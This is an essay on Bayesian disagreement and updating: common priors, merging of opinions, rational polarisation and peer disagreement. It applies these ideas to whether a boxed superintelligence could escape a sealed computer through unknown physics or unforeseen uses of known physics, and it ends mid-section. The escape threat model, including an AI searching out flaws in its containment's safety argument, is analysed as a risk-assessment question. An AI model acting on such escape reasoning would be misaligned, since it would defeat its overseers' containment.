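In an example of Aaronson's, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice answers that she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect his new figure to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. In practice, she might hope only that he will go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgement. Hardly anyone starts an argument about superintelligence expecting the other person to end up at their own figure.

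### Where different priors come from

The main condition these debates fail to meet is a common prior. Each side knows roughly what the other thinks, because both have published their figures and repeated them to each other for years.

Common knowledge also partly fails, because Aumann's argument requires people to trust each other's reports. Aumann noted that even people who respect each other's ability may suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring unpleasant information. A believer may think doubters are avoiding a frightening conclusion, and a doubter may think believers have talked themselves into it. Neither will then treat the other's credence as a fair summary of the evidence.

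The economist Robin Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that different priors alone don't fully explain disagreement, because people also have beliefs about where their priors came from. Your pre-prior, as he calls it, is what you would have believed before you knew which prior you were going to get. It covers both facts about the world and the genes, upbringing and culture that give people their priors. Hanson's main condition is that your actual prior should be what you would get by updating your pre-prior on which priors everybody received.

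This means that if two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, neither can believe that their priors could just as easily have been switched whatever the size of the universe. Each has to think that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only if a finite universe really was more likely, and that the other's prior didn't track the truth in this way. This is hard to maintain if their opinions come from a gene for optimism, because the genes people inherit don't ordinarily depend on the size of the universe.

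A believer who suspects that he would be a doubter if he had read less science fiction as a boy also has to explain why the books he happened to read were a good guide to what machines can do. A doubter trained as an engineer seems to have an easier answer, because she can say her training taught her how often grand designs fail. But what she learned is evidence, which she could share, and Hanson would not count it as part of her prior. Much of what people call their priors in this debate is probably evidence they have forgotten acquiring.

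*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post about Hanson's paper, finds his argument worth careful thought but "not clearly right". Aaronson rejects Hanson's conclusion. He thinks the common prior is a poor idealisation of people, because nothing in physics, biology or logic seems to fix what it would be. He gives the example of Julius Caesar, who set out on the Ides of March thinking he was unlikely to be killed, and suggests that a Caesar who thought it likely would have been somebody else. You can calculate what you would believe with another person's prior without adopting that belief. But Aaronson doesn't think all priors are equally rational, since that would let people justify almost any belief.

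Hanson seems right that an explanation should begin with "we have different priors." But even two people who accept his whole argument learn only that at least one of them should change, not which one or what figure they should agree on.

### The same evidence from different starting points

People with different priors might still hope that evidence will bring them together if they agree about what it means. Suppose a doubter gives a worrying claim a 0.12% chance of being true and a believer gives it 20%, figures from a study in which the two sides argued for weeks. Both then see evidence that they consider ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

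The evidence multiplies each person's odds by ten. The doubter's odds rise from about 0.0012 to 0.012, a credence of 1.2%, and the believer's rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a credence of 71%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly and moved in the same direction. The believer's odds are still about 208 times the doubter's, but the gap between their credences has grown from 20 to 70 percentage points. Both initially thought the claim was probably false, but the believer now thinks it is probably true.

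The next table extends the calculation to more pieces of evidence of the same strength. The pieces have to be independent, so four newsletters reporting one experiment would count as one piece.

| Pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Doubter | Believer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85 |
| 3 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45 |
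| 4 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 8 |

After the second piece of evidence, the doubter's credence has risen almost ninetyfold. But the two people are not closer in percentage points than they were at the start until the fourth piece, so an observer who stopped after the second could easily conclude that discussing the evidence had polarised them, or that the doubter was being stubborn.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people watch the same stream of data indefinitely, their probabilities for everything still to come in the stream will get arbitrarily close (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result informally: rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data. The theorem requires a condition called absolute continuity,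 which Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe as agreement on what events are possible.

Evidence can't persuade someone of a possibility she gives zero probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who is certain that a coin is either fair or two-headed will conclude that it is fair after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, because the 300 tails rule out a two-headed coin. She will go on predicting 50% heads, while someone who had allowed for biased coins will predict about 70%, and further tosses won't bring the two together. Similarly, no evidence can move a doubter who gives a probability of exactly zero to "some method nobody has thought of". Few doubters would say zero if asked, but one who says 0.001% would still need a great deal of evidence to be persuaded.

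The theorem also guarantees agreement only in the limit, as data accumulate indefinitely. There are no data from boxed superintelligences, and evidence about weaker systems is relevant only under assumptions that the two sides also dispute.

### Evidence that people read differently

Blackwell and Dubins showed that people will come to agree about what they will see next, though they may still disagree about what is causing it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a tiny uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence can make people disagree permanently.

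In the simplest example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch an endless public series of signals, each of which is either a or b. If both knew exactly how often each signal appears in each state, the long-run frequency would reveal the state to both of them. But they are slightly unsure of these frequencies. The first person gives state A a prior probability of 1/3 and is almost certain that signal a will appear very close to 70% of the time in state A and 30% in state B. The second gives state A a prior probability of 2/3 and is almost certain that the frequencies are 75% and 25%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are unrelated to the state.

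If signal a turns up 70% of the time, the first person becomes sure of state A. The second had expected 75% or 25%, so she concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to her prior of 2/3. If it turns up 75% of the time, she becomes sure of state A and he returns to his prior of 1/3. Whatever the frequency, at least one of them learns nothing about the state, and their probabilities for state A end up at least 1/3 apart, even though both have seen every signal and agree about how often signal a will appear in future. Before seeing any signals, each is nearly certain of learning the truth and that the other won't.

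People do stop trusting a signal when it behaves strangely, so the example is less contrived than it may look. Acemoglu and colleagues mention inspectors who look for radioactive residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but if the inspectors found it everywhere, they would suspect their instruments.

They prove that some arbitrarily small uncertainties about the frequencies can prevent agreement, while others don't. If a person's uncertainty falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, people still reach agreement. If it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, they may not. They also show that two people may nearly agree for a long time and then diverge, because early data give only coarse information, which both interpret the same way. A few years of convergence would therefore not guarantee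 that a dispute was ending.

In the argument about the box, the evidence is usually that something hasn't happened. Both sides accept that no present system has escaped a sealed computer through physics nobody knew about. Suppose two people each give 20% credence to the claim that a superintelligence could. The first thinks that if such physics existed, increasingly capable AIs would have a 50% chance each year of finding some sign of it. The second thinks only a true superintelligence could find it, and puts the yearly chance at 1%. Neither expects any sign if the claim is false. A year without one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for the first person, whose credence falls to about 11%, and 0.99 for the second, whose credence falls only to about 19.8%.

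After ten such years, if each year counts as separate evidence, the first person's credence is about 0.02% and the second's is about 18%, though they started with the same credence and saw the same thing. The first is probably wrong to count every year as fresh evidence, since whatever kept last year's systems from finding the physics may also stop this year's. But neither took their likelihood ratio from data, which would require a record of how capable an AI has to be before it finds an exploitable physical effect. An experimenter might build part of such a record by leaving a known effect out of an AI's training data and seeing which systems rediscovered it.

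Much of the evidence in these debates is also second-hand. Stults (2009), in *converging and diverging views*, quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes on a researcher who reports a spectacular success in an experiment on extrasensory perception. Jaynes argues that the public learns only that the researcher claims to have seen this under proper precautions, so people who trust the researcher to different degrees will draw different conclusions about what really happened. He thinks scientists reach agreement quickly because they mostly trust each other's reports.

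XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* works through another of Jaynes's examples, in which a Mr N goes on television and says that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if the drug were unsafe, but they disagree about how likely he would be to say so if it were safe.

| Viewer | Credence that the drug is safe, before | Chance Mr N would say this of a safe drug | Credence that the drug is safe, after |
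|---|---|---|---|
| A, who trusts him | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
| B, who is wary of him | 10% | 30% | 3.2% |
| C, who distrusts him | 90% | 99% | 89.9% |

A and B strongly disagreed at first and now nearly agree. A and C had the same opinion of the drug but now have opposite ones, because they disagreed about Mr N. Something similar happens when the head of an AI company warns that its systems may soon be dangerously powerful. A believer takes this as an admission by someone who has seen the systems, while a doubter may think the company would say it anyway to impress investors.

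Jaynes goes further and says that a claim from a source we distrust can make us less likely to believe it. A commenter on Stults's post objected that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the commenter is right in most cases. The claim should lower our credence only if the source is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. For example, a company might praise a product's safety only after something had gone wrong.

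Shared evidence can move people in opposite directions even without distrust. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has disease 1 or disease 2. A test shows high cholesterol, and each becomes more confident in their own diagnosis. This can be rational if high cholesterol is typical of disease 1 in patients with low blood sugar and of disease 2 in patients with high blood sugar.

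As an example with invented numbers, suppose the cholesterol test comes back high 90% of the time when the patient has disease 1 with low blood sugar or disease 2 with high blood sugar, and 10% of the time otherwise. Dr A is 60% confident of disease 1 and 90% confident that blood sugar is low, whichever disease the patient has. For her, a high result is 82% likely under disease 1 and 18% likely under disease 2, so her confidence in disease 1 rises to 87%. Dr B is 40% confident of disease 1 and 90% confident that blood sugar is high. For him, the two likelihoods are reversed, so his confidence in disease 1 falls to 13%. The doctors agree completely about how the diseases and the test work. They could settle most of their disagreement by measuring the patient's blood sugar, but they might not think of that while arguing about cholesterol.

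According to Jern and colleagues, the same evidence can move people's beliefs in opposite directions only when something besides the hypothesis affects the evidence. Otherwise, people who agree about how the evidence arises must move in the same direction, as the doubter at 0.12% and the believer at 20% did. News that the builders have found and blocked another way out of the box can move people in opposite directions, as the cholesterol test does, if they disagree about how many ways out remain.

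Jern and colleagues use this to reinterpret a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one supporting each side, and both groups became more convinced of their own view. This response, which psychologists had taken as plain irrationality, could be rational if participants assumed that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they already believe. The participants may not have assumed this, but an experiment by Jern and colleagues suggests that people do tend to update in the directions their analysis predicts.

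*Rational Polarization*, by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, argues that explanations like these leave out the important fact that people can often predict their own polarisation. On the standard Bayesian view, your credence today has to equal your best estimate of what it will rationally be tomorrow. If someone at 20% expects a year of reading believers' forums to raise them to 40%, and thinks that rise would be rational, they should be at 40% already. Dorst's explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning it isn't obvious how to respond to it rationally. He proves that, if rational updates respect the value of evidence, predictable polarisation can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous.

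Arguments about superintelligence often seem ambiguous in this way, since careful people can read one and not know how much it should change their views. Either side could therefore cite Dorst's explanation, but that wouldn't show that it had used its evidence well. A person who spends a year with like-minded friends may also become more confident simply because nobody contradicts them.

### Whether to move towards a peer

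People who have read the same papers, heard each other's arguments, and regard each other as equally intelligent and careful may still disagree. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. A standard example is two friends who split a restaurant bill evenly, work out the share in their heads, and get $43 and $45. They have the same information and have been equally reliable in the past. Conciliationists say that each should become much less confident and give the other's answer about as much weight as their own. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that if one friend did the sum correctly, the bill still supports her answer, and she needn't give it up just because the other made a mistake.

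Cowen and Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, take a position close to the conciliationists'. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), they argue that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. This is a good reason to move towards their opinion when they know things you don't. It is a weaker reason when you have both seen all the same evidence, because their opinion then contains no new evidence about the box. It may reveal a slip in someone's reasoning, as with the bill, or only a different prior. If it reveals only a different prior, the conciliationist needs something like Hanson's argument that nobody is entitled to favour their own prior just because it is theirs.

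It is also much easier to recognise a peer in the restaurant case, because the friends have compared answers many times and could check them with a calculator. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about superintelligences, so people judge each other's competence partly by their opinions on related questions, such as how quickly AI will improve or how much of physics remains unknown. A believer who thinks a doubter is wrong about most of those questions will not regard the doubter as a peer, and the doubter can dismiss the believer in the same way. Under conciliationism, both then have little reason to revise their views.

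If they do decide to meet halfway, they have to choose how to calculate the halfway point. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which requires the doubter to multiply their credence by 84 and the believer to halve theirs. If the doubter instead multiplies their odds by about 14 and the believer divides theirs by the same factor, they meet at 1.7%. The second method looks fairer if beliefs change by multiplication, as in Bayes' rule, but a believer could reasonably complain that it puts the meeting point much nearer to the doubter.

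Sometimes two people who compare estimates should not move towards each other. In an example of Aumann's, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each makes one private toss. If one gets heads and the other tails, their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3, and after comparing figures both go to 1/2. But if both get heads, both are at 2/3 and should go up to 3/4 once they learn this. Two people who each put the chance of escape at 20% for separate reasons may likewise have grounds for a higher figure if both started lower, but not if they got their 20% from the same book.

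It helps if people report two figures, one for how the arguments seem to them and another for what they believe after allowing for everyone else's opinion. If they publish only the second, a reader can't tell ten separate judgements from one judgement and nine people who deferred to it.

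## Can known physics rule out escape through unknown physics?

The doubter in the argument about the sealed computer says that the machine can reach the outside world only through forces that physicists understand, and that the builders have blocked those. The believer answers that physicists don't know everything. That answer can mean three different things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

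"Unknown physics" can mean laws of nature that nobody has discovered, and few physicists would deny that such laws exist. For example, the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity, doesn't explain dark matter. *A Possible Future Use of the LHC Tunnel* (2025) lists four undeniable facts that the theory fails to describe, and adds that every search for particles that might explain them has failed so far.

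It can also mean that a machine could use undiscovered laws at everyday energies, with whatever chips and wiring it has. Escape through unknown physics requires this to be true, and the existence of dark matter doesn't show that it is.

"Unknown physics" can also mean unforeseen uses and effects of the known laws. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test that released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The result did not require revising any law of physics. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

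The existence of dark matter doesn't show that a computer could use new physical laws, though people who believe in this kind of escape sometimes cite it as if it did. Doubters sometimes overlook in their replies that ruling out new forces doesn't rule out new ways to use the known ones.

### The record of past surprises

In the 19th century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues point out that he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about then. This is a good precedent for people who believe a superintelligence could escape through unknown physics, because radioactivity occurs in ordinary rocks. Kelvin lacked a fact about the matter around him, as did the 10th-century householder who couldn't have recognised an air conditioner.

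The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to argue for what he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford argues that they usually haven't. When the mechanics of Aristotle, Descartes and Newton each prevailed, the evidence of the time also strongly supported the theory that would eventually replace it, which nobody had thought of yet. He concludes that today's best theories probably have equally good rivals that nobody has thought of. A seminar handout by Konstantinou (2022) includes "nothing can travel faster than the speed of light" among the conclusions open to this doubt.

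Critics question whether the record is that bad. Ioannis Votsis, reviewing Stanford's book, objects that its main evidence is three old theories of heredity with little or no experimental support, whereas physicists can calculate some values that match observation to many decimal places. Ruhmkorff (2011) argues in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Stanford gives no evidence that the theories scientists accept today are likely to have such rivals. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of a hidden rival depends on how the scientific community works and how long the theory has been around. This makes a hidden rival to the Standard Model less likely, because thousands of physicists have been trying to improve on it for about half a century.

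In the talk *Renormalisation and Realism*, Butterfield (2026) calls the argument from discarded theories a "paper tiger". He says that past scientists usually distinguished what they had firmly established from what they were guessing, and that later scientists have overturned very little of what was firmly established.

Even if Stanford is right, a new theory usually keeps the successes of the old one. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but Newton's calculations still accurately predict how an apple falls. History is therefore much better evidence that physicists will replace their current theories than that the new theories will change what a desktop computer can do.

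In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert goes further and suggests that some ideas may be permanently beyond us. Brains consume a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savanna, and it would be surprising if that were enough for a complete science. Wolpert also argues that every other species that has ever lived lacked the abilities needed to understand nature fully, so by Laplace's rule of succession humans very probably lack them too. If there have been a billion such species, the rule gives odds of about a billion to one that humans do.

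Wolpert admits that this argument is crude, and its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of reference class. The same rule would have predicted that humans would never discover quantum mechanics. His argument from evolution is more persuasive, but an animal can notice something without understanding it, as a dog can notice a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works.

### Why a usable new force should already have shown up

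In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists would already have noticed any new particle or force strong enough to affect everyday matter. He still expects them to discover more particles and forces. His claim covers only everyday conditions and the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. Frank Wilczek, who proposed the name, writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that experimenters have tested the theory's equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

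Carroll starts from the premise that the laws underlying everyday life form an effective field theory, which describes events below some cutoff energy without requiring anyone to know what happens above it. The Core Theory is one, and it agrees with all the data from everyday conditions. It could still be incomplete in two ways. Known particles could behave differently than physicists think, or there could be additional particles and forces. Carroll argues that neither could make a difference to everyday life.

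He compares energies to address how known particles behave. Physicists measure these energies in electron volts (eV), where one eV is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt.

| Process or limit | Energy per particle, in eV |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
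| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 18 million |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 1 billion |
| Energy up to which colliders have thoroughly explored | 100 billion |

Undiscovered processes at higher energies can affect low-energy events only by changing quantities that experimenters have already measured, such as a particle's mass, or through extra terms that shrink as the energy falls. The largest of these terms are proportional to the energy divided by the cutoff, which is one part in ten billion for an energy of 10 eV and a cutoff of 100 billion eV. This estimate assumes that their coefficients are around one, as physicists find when they know the full theory and can calculate them.

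An effective field theory includes an estimate of where it stops being reliable, so Carroll can explain why the failure of earlier theories is a poor guide to this one. Newton could not have made the same argument, because nothing in his law of gravity indicated where it would fail, whether at high speeds, in very weak gravity or for some unusual kind of matter.

Carroll uses a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry to address whether unknown particles could be passing through everyday matter unnoticed. If an unknown particle can collide with an electron, then an electron colliding with its antiparticle can produce the unknown particle, at a rate physicists can calculate from the strength of the interaction. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured the decay rate of a particle called the Z boson, which depends on how many kinds of light,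 weakly interacting particle the Z boson can decay into. Three kinds of neutrino were already known, and the measured number of kinds was 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

Carroll concludes that no other particle lighter than about 40 billion eV interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as a neutrino does. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the about 10²¹ that pass through a person's body in a lifetime, roughly one interacts with it. Heavier particles could exist, but they must be rare, or their total mass would exceed that of dark matter. If each had a mass of 100 billion eV, a litre of space could contain at most about three.

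This measurement partly answers Stanford and Wolpert, because any unseen product would have made the Z boson decay faster, whether or not a theorist had thought of it.

A force could also be too weak to detect between single particles but add up across many, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for such a force by measuring the forces between objects made of different materials. Any new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, and at a millimetre it must be less than a thousandth as strong. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could still be a billion times as strong as gravity, but that is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

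Physicists also search for new forces in atoms. They compare the light that different isotopes of an element absorb, and plot the differences for one transition against those for another. The points should lie nearly on a straight line, and a new force between electrons and neutrons would bend it. With calcium, *Comprehensive Inclusion of Higher-order Ca+ Isotope Shifts in the King's Plot* (2025) tightened the limit on such a force about tenfold. For ytterbium, *Precision Isotope-Shift Measurement of the 1S0 ↔ 3P2 Transition* (2026) cites a version of the plot with three transitions that departs from the expected pattern by 85 times the measurement uncertainty. But *Isotope shift spectroscopy in mercury vapors* (2025) points out that ordinary distortions of the nucleus can also bend the line, so the ytterbium result isn't yet evidence of a new force. If such a force exists, it is so weak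 that physicists need some of the most precise measurements ever made to look for it.

Carroll adds that the last discovery in fundamental physics with a use in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947. Engineers have since made progress by arranging known particles in cleverer ways.

### What Carroll has to assume

All of this assumes that nature at low energies follows an effective field theory. In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, the physicist Steven Weinberg says any quantum theory will very likely look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it respects relativity and if distant experiments don't influence each other. Physicists have tested these conditions thoroughly, but Weinberg's conclusion is not a theorem.

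Carroll lists some ways in which he could be wrong. The outcomes of quantum measurements might not be purely random, or the world might not be entirely physical. The possibility most relevant to a computer is a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it and a cantaloupe made of the same particles doesn't. Carroll knows of no careful investigation of this possibility, and sees little reason to expect such a force. Every new model of phone is a new arrangement of matter, and none has yet produced an unexplained force, so the novelty of a superintelligence's hardware is weak evidence that it would produce one.

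The philosopher Laura Ruetsche raises a more general objection in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022), arguing that effective field theory makes the sceptic's doubts "retreat a level" instead of removing them. Physicists can show that a wide range of high-energy theories lead to similar low-energy physics, but they chose the range. "Nature isn't beholden to respect those assumptions", she writes in a passage that *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) quotes. This is Stanford's problem applied to families of theories instead of single ones. It is a fair reason to stop short of certainty, but it doesn't explain why decades of measurements at everyday energies have turned up nothing usable.

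Carroll's argument also doesn't rule out unforeseen uses of known laws, since knowing what matter is made of doesn't tell us everything that can be built from it. Artificially evolved circuits, for instance, have relied on electrical effects that their designers never planned. If Carroll is right, the builders have a short, complete list of the forces that could carry a signal out of the box, and they can shield against each one without imagining every way to use it. But they still have to apply the list correctly to a real machine in a real building, and Castle Bravo is the more worrying precedent for that task.

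### The empty sky

Yudkowsky argues from the Fermi paradox that the apparent absence of aliens is weak evidence against powers such as faster-than-light travel. Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015) traces the reasoning to Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that since aliens are not here, they don't exist. In 1980 Frank Tipler added that self-replicating probes travelling at the speed of existing spacecraft could fill the galaxy in under 300 million years.

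Tipler's figure shows that the galaxy would be easy to fill even without faster-than-light travel. Such travel would let visitors reach us from much further away. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a civilisation able and willing to reach us exists within range of slow ships, and a 60% chance that one exists within range of faster-than-light ships. Seeing nobody is then 90% likely if only slow travel is possible, and 40% likely if faster-than-light travel is possible. Seeing nobody should therefore lower a 1% credence in faster-than-light travel to about 0.45%.

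Those figures are invented, and less confident ones make the evidence even weaker. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which the blog Slate Star Codex discusses, replaces single guesses about how common life is with wide ranges. An empty galaxy is then unsurprising, and if nobody else is out there, the lack of visitors is no evidence of how fast they could have travelled. Robert Gray notes in *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* that searches for signals cover a patch of sky no bigger than the Moon at any moment. A speculative forum post, *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that if expanding machines killed everyone they reached, the only observers left would be those the machines had not reached yet, who would see nothing whether or not such machines existed.

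The argument also applies only to powers whose use would be visible across space. A way of getting a message out of a sealed room would not be visible at that distance, so an empty sky is hardly evidence against it.

### Small errors that no intelligence can remove

Some limits come from the difficulty of prediction, so they apply to clever uses of known laws as well as to new laws. In a chaotic system, an initial error e₀ grows to about e₀ × gⁿ after n steps, where g is the factor by which the error grows each step. A forecast becomes useless once its error is as large as the quantity it predicts.

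If each bounce of a pinball between round pins multiplies the error in its predicted position by five, a player who knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre will be wrong by a centimetre after three bounces. A superintelligence that knew it to the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, would be wrong by a centimetre after twelve. Another millionfold improvement would add only nine more bounces, and quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from improving the measurement indefinitely.

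The same limit applies to weather forecasts. A superintelligence could still predict averages and typical behaviour in many chaotic systems, as climate scientists do, though in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

A machine that can keep measuring a chaotic system and correcting its pushes doesn't need long forecasts to steer it, just as a good pinball player doesn't. It doesn't need much force either, because small pushes grow. But a sealed computer with no sensors outside the box can't see what its pushes have done. Chaos might turn a tiny disturbance from the box into a large effect elsewhere, though the machine couldn't choose which effect.

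### When the safety argument is itself wrong

Suppose physicists combine these considerations and report that a sealed computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of letting its occupant out. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should simply adopt that number. It is the probability of escape if the physicists' argument is sound, and the argument might not be. With X for the escape and A for the soundness of the argument, the overall probability is

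P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure.

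At that point, better physics hardly lowers the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example reduces the total by only a tenth of one percent.

The next table applies the formula to the box, with invented numbers for two people who both accept the physicists' calculation.

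| | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escape if the argument is sound | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of escape if it is flawed | 0.1% | 30% |
| Overall chance of escape | 0.0001% | 3% |

Their totals differ by a factor of about 30,000 because they disagree by a factor of 100 about how likely the physicists' argument is to be flawed, and by a factor of 300 about how likely an escape would be if it is flawed.

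Researchers have some evidence about how often careful arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. A safety analysis for an earlier collider, the RHIC, had about 30 steps, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of error overall. Part of the case for the RHIC's safety was that cosmic rays had long been causing similar collisions without destroying the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument was flawed, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and still found the risk to be very small.

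A doubter can accept these error rates and still object that most errors would not help the machine escape. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Escape through unknown physics requires a flaw in the theory. The new physics would also have to work at everyday energies, the machine's hardware would have to be able to produce it, and the machine would have to discover it without a laboratory. If each of these three conditions has a one-in-ten chance given the ones before, the chance of escape after a failure of the theory is one in a thousand. An overlooked use of known physics, which would be a flaw in the model, seems much more likely.

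The believer's best answer, I think the doubter should concede, is that a collider doesn't look for mistakes in its own safety report.

A superintelligence might search for flaws and exploit one that would never matter by accident. How much this raises the probability of escape depends on whether there is a flaw to find, which a record of past errors can't show. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about colliders. They think few people would dispute that we have very little idea what probability to use.

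They also answer the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. When the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, someone who is nearly certain that the machine would escape should lower their estimate to allow for doubt about their own argument.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. The sealed computer is a harder case, because a machine that wants to get out gives us some reason to think that running it is riskier than not running it. A related worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could justify any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses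 this worry because the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of AI disaster in general, but the doubter gives escape through unknown physics a tiny probability, so the worry still applies there.

The builders can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar black holes produced by cosmic rays, yet it has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that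 both are flawed is one in a million. Independence is difficult to achieve for a sealed computer, because most arguments that it would stay sealed rely on the same physics.

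## When does a thought experiment give someone a reason to change their mind?

Arguments about unknown capabilities often rely on imaginary people, such as the 10th-century householder who can't make sense of an air conditioner. Nobody has observed him, so it isn't obvious why thinking about him should change how confident anyone is about anything. But physicists have sometimes been right to change their minds because of imagined cases. The usual example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies.

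Followers of Aristotle held that heavy things fall faster than light ones. As Galileo stated their view, a body ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast (quoted in Schrenk 2004, *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*). Galileo answered them in his 1638 dialogue, *Two New Sciences*. A character called Sagredo says he has compared a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more with a half-pound musket ball, and that the cannon ball lands less than a hand's span ahead when both fall from 200 cubits (extract in the University of Virginia's *GALILEO ON ARISTOTLE AND ACCELERATION*). Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, adds that he can prove the point without any experiment.

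Suppose a ten-pound ball falls at a speed of 10 and a one-pound ball at a speed of 1. Now tie them together. The slow ball should hold the fast one back, so the pair should fall at less than 10. But the pair weighs eleven pounds, so it should fall at 11. It can't do both. The argument uses three beliefs:

1. A heavier body falls faster than a lighter one.
2. A slow body tied to a fast one slows it down.
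3. Two bodies tied together weigh more than either does alone.

Galileo's opponents already held all three beliefs when they heard the argument, so they had to give up at least one. They couldn't dismiss the argument by doubting someone's word, as they might have done with Sagredo's test.

Galileo concluded that the balls fall equally fast, but this doesn't follow from the contradiction alone. An Aristotelian could keep the belief that heavier bodies fall faster and give up the belief that a slower ball holds back a faster one tied to it, since two balls tied together become one body, in which no part holds back another. Galileo's conclusion requires the assumption that nothing except weight affects a body's speed. Two one-pound balls then fall side by side, and tying them together shouldn't change their speed, so a two-pound body falls as fast as a one-pound body. Adding a pound at a time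 extends this to every weight.

The extra assumption is false in air. The philosopher James Robert Brown points out in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that real cannon balls land before musket balls. Galileo limited the argument to bodies of the same material, and in the 1590s he thought it was compatible with different materials falling at different speeds.

### Where the knowledge comes from

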